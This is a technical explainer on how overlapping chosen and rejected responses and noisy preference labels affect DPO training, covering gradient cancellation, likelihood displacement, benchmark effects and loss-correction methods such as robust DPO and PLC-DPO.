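# Overlapping chosen and rejected responses in DPO training: noise, benchmark losses and remedies

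## How DPO learns from response pairs, and what overlap and noise mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A person or another model has judged the chosen response to be the better of the two. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO replaces both steps with training on a fixed set of pairs, using one loss function.

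The two responses in a pair often share much of their text. They answer the same question, frequently come from the same model, and sometimes differ only by a small, deliberate edit. Researchers disagree about how this overlap affects training. Some think it corrupts the signal, some think it mostly cancels out, and others think it helps by isolating the difference that matters. Part of the disagreement is factual, but part arises because researchers use both "overlap" and "noise" to mean several different things.

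### From labelled pairs to a loss

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

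DPO usually starts from a model trained to imitate given responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT makes a model better at following instructions, but Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that it does not necessarily align the model's outputs with preferences. Imitation data contains answers to copy but doesn't show which of two plausible answers is better. DPO trains one copy of the SFT model and keeps a second copy frozen as the reference model.

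In the original method, the SFT model writes two responses to a prompt and people say which they prefer. Many other methods now exist, and *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) sorts the common ones into three types. In the first, one model writes both responses and a reward model picks the winner. In the second, two different models write one response each and a reward model picks the winner. In the third, two models also write one each, but the stronger model's response wins automatically, without anyone comparing the two responses.

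To learn from such labels, DPO needs an assumption about where they come from. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a hidden reward r and makes the better response win more often, though not always:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here, σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

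The remaining step connects these hidden rewards to the language model itself. RLHF tries to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a parameter called beta (β) sets the size of the penalty. That problem has a known exact solution. Writing x for the prompt, y for a response, π for the trained model's probability and πref for the reference model's:

π(y | x) = πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

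Z(x) is a normalising term that sums over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to estimate in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it. What is left involves only probabilities that the two models can compute. The log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's is the log-ratio, and the loss for one pair is

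margin = β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected)

DPO loss = −log σ(margin)

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. Before the first update, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio and margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training moves the chosen response's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected one's to −3, the margin becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. With a β of 0.5, a gap of only 1 between the log-ratios gives the same loss, so the model has to move further from the reference model to reach a given loss when β is smaller.

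Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.5, and so the same loss, even though the chosen response has become less probable than it was before training. This drop is called likelihood displacement, and it matters a good deal to the argument about overlap.

### The loss as a sum over tokens

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so is its log-ratio. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, write the DPO loss out in this form:

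margin = β × (sum of the chosen tokens' log-ratios − sum of the rejected tokens' log-ratios)

Each token's log-ratio depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens in its response, but the preference label applies to the whole response. DPO adds the log-ratios of all tokens in the chosen response and subtracts those of all tokens in the rejected response, with equal weight regardless of how much each token affected the preference.

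A small example will serve throughout. The prompt asks how many apples there are in three bags of four.

- Chosen: "3 × 4 = 12, so there are 12 apples."
- Rejected: "3 × 4 = 12, so there are 14 apples."

If every word, number and mark counts as one token (real tokenisers split text somewhat differently), each response has 12 tokens. The first nine, up to and including "are", are the same in both. The tenth is "12" in one response and "14" in the other, and the last two, "apples" and the full stop, are the same again. The rejected response is wrong only because of its tenth token. Its multiplication and grammar are correct, but all 12 of its tokens have a minus sign in the loss. The terms for the first nine cancel because the same tokens have a plus sign in the chosen response. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) opens with much the same complaint, illustrated with a rejected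 answer in which DPO also penalises the correct parts of the arithmetic.

A model trained with DPO on labels for whole responses can, in principle, learn sensible credit for single tokens. The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the same loss by treating each token as a separate decision. They find that in the ideal solution, β times a token's log-ratio equals that token's own reward plus the change in expected future reward from writing it. In the apples example, writing "14" turns a response that was heading for the right answer into a wrong one, so the expected reward drops and that token's log-ratio should be strongly negative. The word "apples" afterwards changes the expected reward little.

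That describes the optimum, however. The loss on the apples pair alone constrains only the total gap between the responses, so it is the same whether that gap comes entirely from "12" and "14" or partly from "apples" and the full stop. How the gap is divided among the tokens depends on the other pairs in the dataset and how the network generalises between them. Much of the dispute over overlap is about how well this concentrates the gap on the tokens that differ.

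### What counts as overlap

Overlap is often measured by edit distance or Jaccard similarity. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. Huang and Goyal compute it on tokens, and for the apples pair it is 1. Jaccard similarity ignores order. It is the number of distinct tokens the two responses share, divided by the number of distinct tokens that appear in either. The chosen response has 11 distinct tokens (it uses "12" twice) and the rejected response has those 11 plus "14", so the similarity is 11/12.

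Neither number says what kind of overlap a pair has, and the kinds behave differently in training.

- Identical pairs. The responses match token for token. The margin is zero whatever the model does, so the pair costs computation and teaches nothing.
- A shared prefix, such as the nine opening tokens of the apples pair. Both the tokens and everything before them are the same, so the model computes exactly the same probabilities twice.
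- Shared spans after the point of divergence. "Apples" follows "12" in one response and "14" in the other. The token is the same but the context is not, so the probabilities can differ and so can the log-ratios.
- The same common words in different places. Two responses with quite separate wording will still both contain "the", "is" and a number of commas, and such frequent words can make up a good part of what an order-blind measure counts as shared.
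- Different words with the same meaning. "There are twelve apples, since three times four is twelve." makes the same claim as the chosen response. Counted as before, only 4 of the 18 distinct tokens in the two sentences appear in both.

Mixing up these kinds leads to mistakes. Dutulescu and colleagues criticise an earlier method, AAO, which gives less weight to tokens that have a close match in the other response. AAO matches tokens using input embeddings, the vectors a model stores for tokens before it takes any context into account. A rejected token therefore counts as shared if the same token appears anywhere in the chosen response. In their example, the wrong operand "2" counts as shared because the chosen response has a "2" somewhere else. The same problem arises in the apples pair, where the "12" that makes the chosen response right also appears in the rejected response, in "3 × 4 =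 12". A method that ignores position when matching tokens would count this decisive token as shared.

To measure overlap in meaning, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, used a separate model to turn each response into a vector, then measured the angle between the two vectors in each pair. By that measure, HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, has many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, probably because models of one family wrote the responses in HH-RLHF, while UltraFeedback draws on 17 different models. The measure reflects topic and phrasing more than correctness, so the apples pair would presumably score as nearly the same, although one answer is right and the other wrong.

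### Two things called noise

Label noise is error in which response of a pair counts as better. Shen and colleagues model it as a swap: with some probability p, the chosen and rejected responses trade places. Zhu and colleagues use two versions. In one, every label flips with the same fixed probability. In the other, the flip probability depends on how close the responses are in true reward:

P(flip) = 1 − σ(α × (true reward of better − true reward of worse))

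α represents the annotator's reliability. When α is 1, the annotator mislabels 45% of pairs whose rewards differ by 0.2, and less than 2% of pairs whose rewards differ by 4. The formula depends only on the rewards, not on the text. Two responses can differ in one token and have very different rewards, as in the apples pair, or differ in every token and be equally good. Whether near-identical responses usually have nearly equal rewards is an empirical question.

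Human labels look uncertain. Shen and colleagues cite agreement of 76% for preferences over summaries and 73% between annotators on general instructions, though some of that disagreement will be about genuine ties. When they swapped 30% of the labels in their own experiments, reward models trained on the altered data kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The models' confidence shrank towards 50%, but they mostly still ranked the right response higher. This robustness does not necessarily carry over to DPO, where the same bad labels act directly on the probabilities of the text a model writes.

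Token-level noise is credit or blame that a token receives from its response's label without having caused that label. Unlike label noise, it can occur even when the annotator makes no mistake. In the apples pair, the label is correct, but the word "apples" still gets a minus sign because it follows a wrong number. If the labels were swapped, the pair would have label noise, and "14" would earn credit. Correcting or discarding labels would address the label noise in the swapped pair but not the blame on "apples" in the original, which is why some remedies work on pairs and others on tokens.

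Papers do not always distinguish overlap from noise. Zhu and colleagues present the rejected response "The capital of Australia is Sydney, as it is the largest city" as a case of a flipped label, then object that DPO penalises fluent words such as "as it is the largest city" that did not cause the error. But that objection also holds when the label is right. Their method combines the two ideas as well, since it uses token weights to limit the damage from flipped labels.

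Huang and Goyal use yet another definition of noise. Their "noisy differences" are differences between the two responses that are unrelated to quality, such as writing style in a factual answer, or that make the chosen response worse. By this definition, more shared text generally means less noise. Papers can therefore disagree about whether overlap adds noise or reduces it, and still be right by their own definitions.

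### Overlap in released data

Identical pairs occur in real training data. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) report substantial noise in the DPO set released with Light-R1, a project on training models to write long mathematical reasoning. They describe the noise as mainly repeated queries and pairs whose chosen and rejected responses were identical. They removed duplicate queries, then discarded pairs in which both responses reached the same final answer, which left 1,659 of 3,000 samples.

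The loss of nearly 45% does not measure textual overlap, because it combines both filters and an unknown part of it is repeated questions. The answer check also removes pairs with entirely different derivations if they reach the same number, and it keeps pairs like the apples one, where 11 of the 12 positions match but the answers differ. The cleaning does show that a released preference set contained pairs with nothing to learn from, and that its makers had not caught them.

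Counts of identical or near-identical text are hard to find for other datasets. Djuhera and colleagues come closest. They used an independent reward model to score both responses in every pair of five widely used open DPO datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), its scores matched the label in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest near-identical responses as one possible reason, and they note that the reward differences in HelpSteer cluster around zero. This is evidence that the responses have similar scores, but it doesn't show how many pairs have similar text.

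The fifth set, Code-Preference-Pairs, has overlap by design. It holds over 55,000 pairs, each made of a working program and a version with bugs planted in it. The working version also carries inline explanations, so even these are not pure minimal-edit pairs, which differ only in what makes one response better or worse. Huang and Goyal's sets, with responses sampled freely from one or two models, have less overlap, with average edit distances from 370 to 542 tokens. Edit distance grows with length, so these figures are hard to compare across datasets (400 edits is a large change to a 500-token response but a small one to a 4,000-token response), but the paired responses clearly differ by much more than a word. The amount of overlap in DPO training data depends heavily on who wrote the responses and how.

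### The benchmarks

Claims that overlap helps or hurts usually rest on a handful of standard tests.

- AlpacaEval 2 reports how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a fixed GPT-4 baseline, often with a correction for answer length.
- Arena-Hard reports a similar win rate, on harder prompts and against its own baseline.
- MT-Bench has a judge model score conversations of several turns on a scale of 10.
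- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, scored on the final answer.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

GSM8K and MMLU have answer keys. Scores on the other three benchmarks depend on the preferences of the judge model. Huang and Goyal used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for all three, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from papers that used a different judge. Scores on the judged benchmarks can also move in opposite directions. In one of Huang and Goyal's runs, which used pairs where the stronger model's response was automatically labeled as chosen, DPO lowered a small Llama model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 14.15 to 10.31 but raised its Arena-Hard score from 10.88 to 14.94.

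## What DPO's gradient does to shared text

Training moves a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Differentiating the DPO loss for one pair gives that direction. The reference model never changes, so its probabilities drop out, leaving

step = learning rate × β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here ∇ log π(chosen) is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. Each step adds the chosen response's gradient and subtracts the rejected one's. The factors in front of the bracket only set the length of the step. One of them, σ(−margin), differs from pair to pair. It starts at 1/2, shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, and exceeds 1/2 if the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of DPO without this factor can make the language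 model degenerate.

A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The loss weights all tokens equally, but some contribute much more to the gradient than others. Dutulescu and colleagues note that a token's gradient with respect to the logits (the raw scores the model converts into probabilities) has a total size of 2(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient for a token with a probability of 0.3 is therefore 70 times as large as for one with a probability of 0.99.

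### Identical pairs and shared openings

For an identical pair, the bracket is zero, so the loss stays at log 2 throughout training. This distorts the training curve a little: if a tenth of the pairs are identical, the average loss can't fall below about 0.07.

The first nine tokens of the apples pair cancel in the gradient, as they do in the margin. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe this cancellation in an appendix to *TAB-PO*, a paper about extracting structured records from text, where the two responses often differ only in a label or a link. They consider it a drawback because, if the SFT model gives a correct token in the shared opening a low probability, DPO does nothing to raise it. This is one reason their method adds a separate term for such tokens.

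*Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which trains reasoning models on pairs taken from branching solution trees, masks the shared opening to keep it out of the gradient. In plain DPO, the mask changes neither the margin nor the gradient, because the masked terms already cancel.

The cancellation depends on both sides having equal coefficients. Some DPO variants divide each response's log-probability by its length, so a shared opening keeps a small net gradient if the lengths differ. The same is true of methods that reweight only one response. Dutulescu and colleagues leave chosen tokens at a weight of 1 and give rejected tokens weights between about 0.27 and 0.73. A token in a shared opening therefore has a net positive coefficient, so their method mildly raises its probability, much as SFT would.

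Even in plain DPO, the probability of a shared opening can change. The opening's own terms cancel in the gradient, but the later tokens' terms update weights that the opening also uses. In the apples pair, "12" also appears in the opening, in "3 × 4 = 12". Suppose that only the output layer learns, the final set of weights that turns the model's internal state into logits. Training the model to prefer "12" to "14" at the tenth token then also raises the probability of "12" at the fifth, provided the internal states at the two positions are similar. This raises the log-probability of both responses equally, so it doesn't change the margin.

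Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) work out the consequence for responses that differ only in their last token in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. If the two candidates for that token start out equally probable, one small step raises the log-probability of the chosen candidate by D and lowers that of the rejected one by D. If the same step changes the shared opening's log-probability by A, the chosen response's log-probability changes by A + D and the rejected one's by A − D. Both change in the same direction if |A| is larger than D, which is more likely with longer openings because A adds up over more tokens.

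### Shared words after the point of divergence

The word "apples" has a different context in each response, so its two gradients cancel only in part. A simplified model is enough to work out by hand what remains. Suppose that

- only the output layer learns,
- the model has just two tokens to choose from at this position, "apples" and one alternative,
- the hidden states (the internal vectors from which the output layer computes its logits) have length 1 in both contexts, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9,
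- the other positions in the responses have no effect on this one.

If "apples" has probability p in a context with hidden state h, the gradient of its log-probability is (1 − p)h for the weights of "apples" and −(1 − p)h for those of the alternative, and its squared length is 2(1 − p)². If "apples" has probability q in the other context, the inner product of the two contexts' gradients, which measures how far they point the same way, is 2(1 − p)(1 − q) × 0.9.

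A small step changes any log-probability by an amount proportional to the inner product of its gradient with the step. For "apples" in the chosen response, that is the squared length of its own gradient minus the inner product of the two. If the model gives "apples" a probability of 0.9 after "12" and 0.6 after "14", the result is

0.02 − 0.08 × 0.9 = −0.052

So "apples" becomes less probable in the chosen response. The model already gave the word a high probability there, so the chosen term has little effect. It gave the word a lower probability after "14", so the rejected term is larger, and it lowers the same output weights. If the two probabilities are swapped, the result is 0.32 − 0.08 × 0.9 = +0.248, and the word becomes more probable.

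| Probability of "apples" after "12" | Probability of "apples" after "14" | Change in the chosen response | Change in the rejected response | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.052 | −0.248 | +0.196 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.248 | +0.052 | +0.196 |

The gap between the responses grows by the same amount either way, and the DPO loss depends only on this gap. If "apples" has a probability of 0.9 in both contexts, the chosen response's change is only +0.002 because the terms cancel almost completely. The outcome depends on how similar the model's representations of the two contexts are and on which context makes the shared word more predictable, neither of which edit distance measures.

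The responses diverge at the tenth token, where the context is still the same. On the same scale, the log-probability of "12" changes by 1 − P(12) + P(14), which is never negative. If P(12) starts at 0.7 and P(14) at 0.2, the log-probability of "12" rises by 0.5 and that of "14" falls by 1.5. A shared word that loses 0.052 offsets only about a tenth of the 0.5 gain, but ten such words would lose 0.52 in total, making the chosen response less probable overall.

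Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this for pairs that differ in one token. To first order, the shared tokens before the difference keep their probability, the chosen token at the difference gains probability, and every shared token after it loses probability in the chosen response. The total drop in probability is therefore larger when the shared ending is longer. The proof treats the logits at each position as free variables and in effect gives the two contexts a cosine of 1. It also assumes that each later shared token is at least as probable in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and that every alternative token is at most as probable. The direction of the result depends on this last assumption. The second row of the table violates it, and the shared word there gains probability.

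Real models train all their layers and have vocabularies of many thousands of tokens, so the numbers here show which directions are possible but give little evidence of typical sizes.

### Gradient entanglement

The same calculation applies to whole responses. Yuan and colleagues write the effect of one small step as

change in log π(chosen) ≈ C × (‖c‖² − c·r)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C × (c·r − ‖r‖²)

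where c and r are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, c·r is their inner product, and C is the positive factor from the start of this section. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, and they call this dependence gradient entanglement. The chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths.

| Inner product of the two gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response |
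|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than the chosen gradient's squared length only | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than the rejected gradient's squared length only | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients can't exceed both of their squared lengths, so a small enough step never lowers the chosen response's probability while raising the rejected one's. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer in practice, so the usual failure is that both probabilities fall.

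Entanglement depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the cosine between them. Two gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 meet both conditions, but at a cosine of 0.5 the chosen response's probability falls if the rejected gradient is more than twice as long as the chosen one. A long shared opening adds the same vector to both gradients, which tends to raise their cosine even though that vector cancels out of the step. This limits what we can conclude from a result in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed the most frequent tokens from the calculation and found a lower average cosine at every checkpoint they measured. They present this as a diagnostic and don't claim that masking removes entanglement in general.

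Yuan and colleagues tested their account in two settings. In the first, they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities tended to fall together, with the rejected ones falling further. The chosen log-probability consistently rose under CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which each add a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The theory predicts this, because such a term gives the chosen gradient more weight relative to the rejected one. But this experiment did not vary how much text the responses shared.

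The second one did. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, to label the sentiment of tweets, then trained it with DPO on several versions of the same task:

- a single differing token ("Positive." against "Negative."),
- a short shared ending ("Positive sentiment." against "Negative sentiment."),
- a long shared ending ("Positive sentiment based on my judgement." and its opposite),
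- a shared opening and ending ("It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." and its opposite).

Among the first three versions, the chosen response's log-probability rose only with the single token, and it fell further with the long ending than with the short one. The cosine between the two gradients soon turned negative with the single token. It was positive with both shared endings and higher with the long one. In the fourth version, the token-level gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were much more alike, with cosines close to 1 for some.

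This is good evidence that a shared ending can make the chosen response less likely, since little else changed between versions. It is weaker evidence for the exact condition on the inner product. Yuan and colleagues report that in both versions with a shared ending, the inner product was within the range where the chosen response should have become more likely, but the response became less likely. They suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. The condition also describes one step on one pair, whereas in training every pair changes the same weights, and here all the pairs had the same ending.

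They propose two remedies but do not test either. Normalized Preference Optimization divides each response's gradient by its own length before subtracting. Both conditions then hold regardless of length, and the word in the first row of the apples table would gain a little in the chosen response instead of losing. But training would have to compute the two gradients separately for every pair, which the usual batched procedure does not do. The gradients from the shared opening would also no longer cancel when the two lengths differ. Sparse Preference Optimization learns a mask over the tokens and penalizes the number it keeps, so that only tokens that contrast the two responses count towards the margin.

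### Likelihood displacement

Gradient entanglement describes a single step, whereas likelihood displacement can build up over a whole training run. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) say displacement occurs for a dataset if training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. It occurs for a single pair if training lowers the log-probability of that pair's chosen response. A dataset can therefore show displacement even when many of its chosen responses become more likely.

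Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the chosen response loses goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In the apples pair, the displacement would be benign if training shifted probability from the chosen wording to "There are twelve apples", and catastrophic if it shifted it to "there are 13 apples". Distinguishing the two cases requires more than the chosen response's log-probability alone.

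Displacement can occur without shared text. Razin and colleagues trained three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) with DPO on one prompt at a time, using single-token responses. The probability of the chosen token dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in every run. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, though the tokens that gained probability included "yes" and other spellings of the same word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained.

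This contradicts the output-layer calculation above, in which the chosen token at the point of divergence always gains. That calculation held the hidden state fixed, but training a real model also moves the hidden state towards the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, the rows of weights that produce their logits. That difference can point well away from the chosen token's vector. When it does, a third token whose vector lies closer to the difference gains at the chosen token's expense. Razin and colleagues extend this reasoning to longer responses with CHES, a score for how similar two responses are inside the model.

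In longer runs, the chosen response's log-probability can start falling late. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which it climbs slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's log-probability falls throughout. In *3D-Properties* (2024), Yan, Miao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a toy model with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. As the probability of the rejected responses approached zero, the probability of the chosen ones began to fall too, and responses that appeared in no training pair became more likely. They suggest that chosen responses fall along with rejected ones because the two often share tokens and patterns. But each response in their toy model is a single option with no tokens to share, so the decline there must have come through the network's shared weights.

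Once a chosen response starts to lose probability, it may not recover. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen responses over four epochs (passes through the data). Of those that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. With a modified loss that holds a response more tightly to the reference model the more probability it has lost, the figure was 4.21%.

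### Why near-identical pairs may keep a large gradient weight

A pair's gradient weight shrinks only as its margin grows, and text that cancels adds nothing to the margin. In the apples pair, one step widens the gap between "12" and "14" by 2 on the scale used above and the gap on "apples" by about 0.2, so nearly all of the margin has to come from the position where the numbers differ.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the margin needs to reach 2, where the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.12. The chosen response's log-ratio must then exceed the rejected one's by 20. If all of that comes from the tenth token, the odds of "12" over "14" have to grow by a factor of about 485 million. If the responses differed at 100 positions and each contributed equally, each would contribute 0.2, and the odds at each position would have to grow by only about 22%.

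*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the same relation in a simpler setting, where each response is a list of numerical features and the margin is a weighted sum of the differences between the two lists. Every pair starts with a weight of 1/2. The equations imply that a single step widens the margin in proportion to the squared size of the feature difference. If one pair's difference is half the size of another's, its margin at first grows a quarter as fast, so its weight stays near 1/2 for longer.

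The update can be small even when the weight is large, because the weight multiplies a difference between gradients that may be small. Training on other pairs can also widen the margin and so lower the weight, for instance if many of them train the model to multiply correctly. But while the weight stays high, the pair keeps pushing "12" up and "14" down long after the model prefers the right answer, and each step also disturbs the shared words that follow. If the annotator had swapped the labels, the same prolonged push would favour "14".

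## The case that near-identical pairs carry unreliable labels

When two responses are about equally good, which one gets labeled as chosen is close to random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, a response whose reward is 0.2 higher still loses 45% of comparisons. If responses with nearly the same text usually have nearly the same quality, near-identical pairs will have the least reliable labels in a preference dataset. Yet at the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same gradient weight of 1/2, however close the comparison was.

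Strictly speaking, the 45% are not errors. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out the margin that minimises the DPO loss when a response wins with probability P:

ideal margin = log[P / (1 − P)]

For P = 55%, the log-odds are 0.2, which is the reward difference. With many labels per pair, DPO would learn that the two responses are nearly equal. But a typical dataset has one label per pair, so the observed preference is 100% and its log-odds are infinite. Nothing in that pair's loss then stops the margin from growing past 0.2, and 45% of the time the label is wrong and the margin grows in the wrong direction. Other pairs can counteract this only to the extent that the model generalises between them.

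Annotators also make actual mistakes. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, treat uncertainty and mislabelling as separate kinds of noise. Suppose careless annotators reverse 20% of all labels, regardless of the pair. A 55% preference then shows up as 53%, and its ideal margin drops from 0.2 to 0.12. A 95% preference shows up as 77%, and its ideal margin drops from 2.9 to 1.2. The better response stays ahead as long as random reversals affect fewer than half of the labels. The overall noise rate may well be high, as *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put it at 20–40% for both human and model annotators. It also cites a study in which 10% more noise cut DPO's win rate by as much as 30%.

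### Similar text and similar quality

The weak step in this argument is inferring similar quality from similar text. The coin-toss argument applies to pairs with a small quality gap. The responses in the apples pair overlap, but their quality gap isn't small, and the label is certain.

Overlap also limits the damage a wrong label can do in one step, because DPO's update depends on the difference between the two responses' gradients. That difference is often small for close paraphrases but large for two equally good essays in different words, so an arbitrary label pushes the model hard towards one of the essays. Pairs of nearly equal quality therefore probably do more harm per step when the responses share little text. This difference in harm may shrink over a long run, since near-identical pairs can keep a large gradient weight for longer.

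### Correcting the loss

One remedy keeps the data as it is and changes the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same known probability ε, below 1/2. Write L for a pair's DPO loss with the correct label and L′ for its loss with the two responses swapped. Ordinary DPO on flipped labels has an average loss of (1 − ε)L + εL′, which is not L. The aim is to find a combination

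a × (loss as labelled) + b × (loss with the label swapped)

whose average is L. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the combination equals aL + bL′. With probability ε it is wrong, and the combination equals aL′ + bL. The average is therefore

[a(1 − ε) + bε] × L + [aε + b(1 − ε)] × L′

This equals L if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so

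robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with the label swapped] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses the same two losses but adds them:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) × loss as labelled + ε × loss with the label swapped

This is label smoothing, which treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. It is biased because its average over the label flips does not equal L. The two corrections also change the gradient weight in opposite directions. The last two columns use ε = 0.2.

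| Loss | Gradient weight | At margin 0 | At margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−margin) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | σ(−margin) − ε | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | σ(−margin) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Conservative DPO stops widening the margin at log[(1 − ε)/ε], here about 1.39, and pulls it back if it goes further. Robust DPO keeps widening the margin because its loss on a single pair has no minimum. That loss is right on average over many labels, but it doesn't correct the error when a pair's only label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it pushes such a pair harder in the wrong direction than DPO does.

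Noise also makes data less informative. For a simplified class of models, their bounds imply that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 100 times as many at 45%, the rate at which labels favor the worse response in the opening example.

Robust DPO's single flip rate, ε, fits poorly if the noise is concentrated in near-ties. Suppose three quarters of the pairs are clear and have a flip rate of 5%, while the rest are near-ties with a rate of 45%, for an average of 15%. Let L be the DPO loss under the correct label and L′ the loss under the flipped one. With ε set to 0.15, the average robust loss on a near-tie is 0.57L + 0.43L′, hardly better than ordinary DPO's 0.55L + 0.45L′. On a clear pair it is 1.14L − 0.14L′, which overcorrects.

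In the main experiment, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier ranked the continuations. Chowdhury and colleagues discarded all pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, then flipped 40% of the remaining labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. The experiment shows that robust DPO copes with reversed labels on clear comparisons, but it provides little evidence about near-ties because they were excluded.

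The two losses have done worse in other tests. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, trained the small model phi-2 on OASST1, a dataset of assistant conversations, with 10% to 40% of labels flipped. Robust DPO did worse than plain DPO at all four noise rates, and conservative DPO did worse at three of them.

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, found that conservative DPO scored below DPO on MT-Bench at every flip rate from 5% to 75%, whether the original labels came from people or from GPT-4 Turbo. Tuning β at the 5% rate did not close the gap. But DPO's scores hardly changed when labels were flipped. With GPT-4 Turbo's labels, it scored 6.99 on clean data, 7.08 with half the labels flipped and 6.98 with three quarters flipped, against 6.75 for the SFT model. Labels carry no information when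 half of them are flipped, so the gain over SFT can't have come from learning which responses were better. This makes MT-Bench a poor test of robustness to wrong labels in this set-up, though conservative DPO's drop to 5.46 at the highest flip rate suggests that the method itself did some harm.

### Correcting individual labels

Other methods estimate which labels are wrong. PLC-DPO, introduced by Cho, Ahn and Yun in August 2026, treats each pair as a mixture of three cases: clean, flipped and tied.

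1. Training starts with plain DPO, for the first 7% of steps in the main experiments.
2. After that, the method takes each pair's current margin and standardises it, subtracting a running average over recent batches and dividing by a running standard deviation. Call the result z.
3. It computes three scores. The clean score rises with z, the flip score falls with z, and the tie score falls as z moves away from zero in either direction. A softmax turns the scores into three weights that sum to 1.
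4. The clean weight multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, and the flip weight multiplies the DPO loss with the label swapped. The tie weight multiplies log(1 + e^|margin|), which is smallest when the margin is zero.
5. The method blends this corrected loss with plain DPO. The corrected part counts for more when one of the three weights dominates, up to a maximum of 85%.

The method is based on the idea that a model learns the general pattern of preferences first, so a label that still conflicts with the model's predictions after some training is probably wrong. It needs no clean data and takes about as long to run as DPO.

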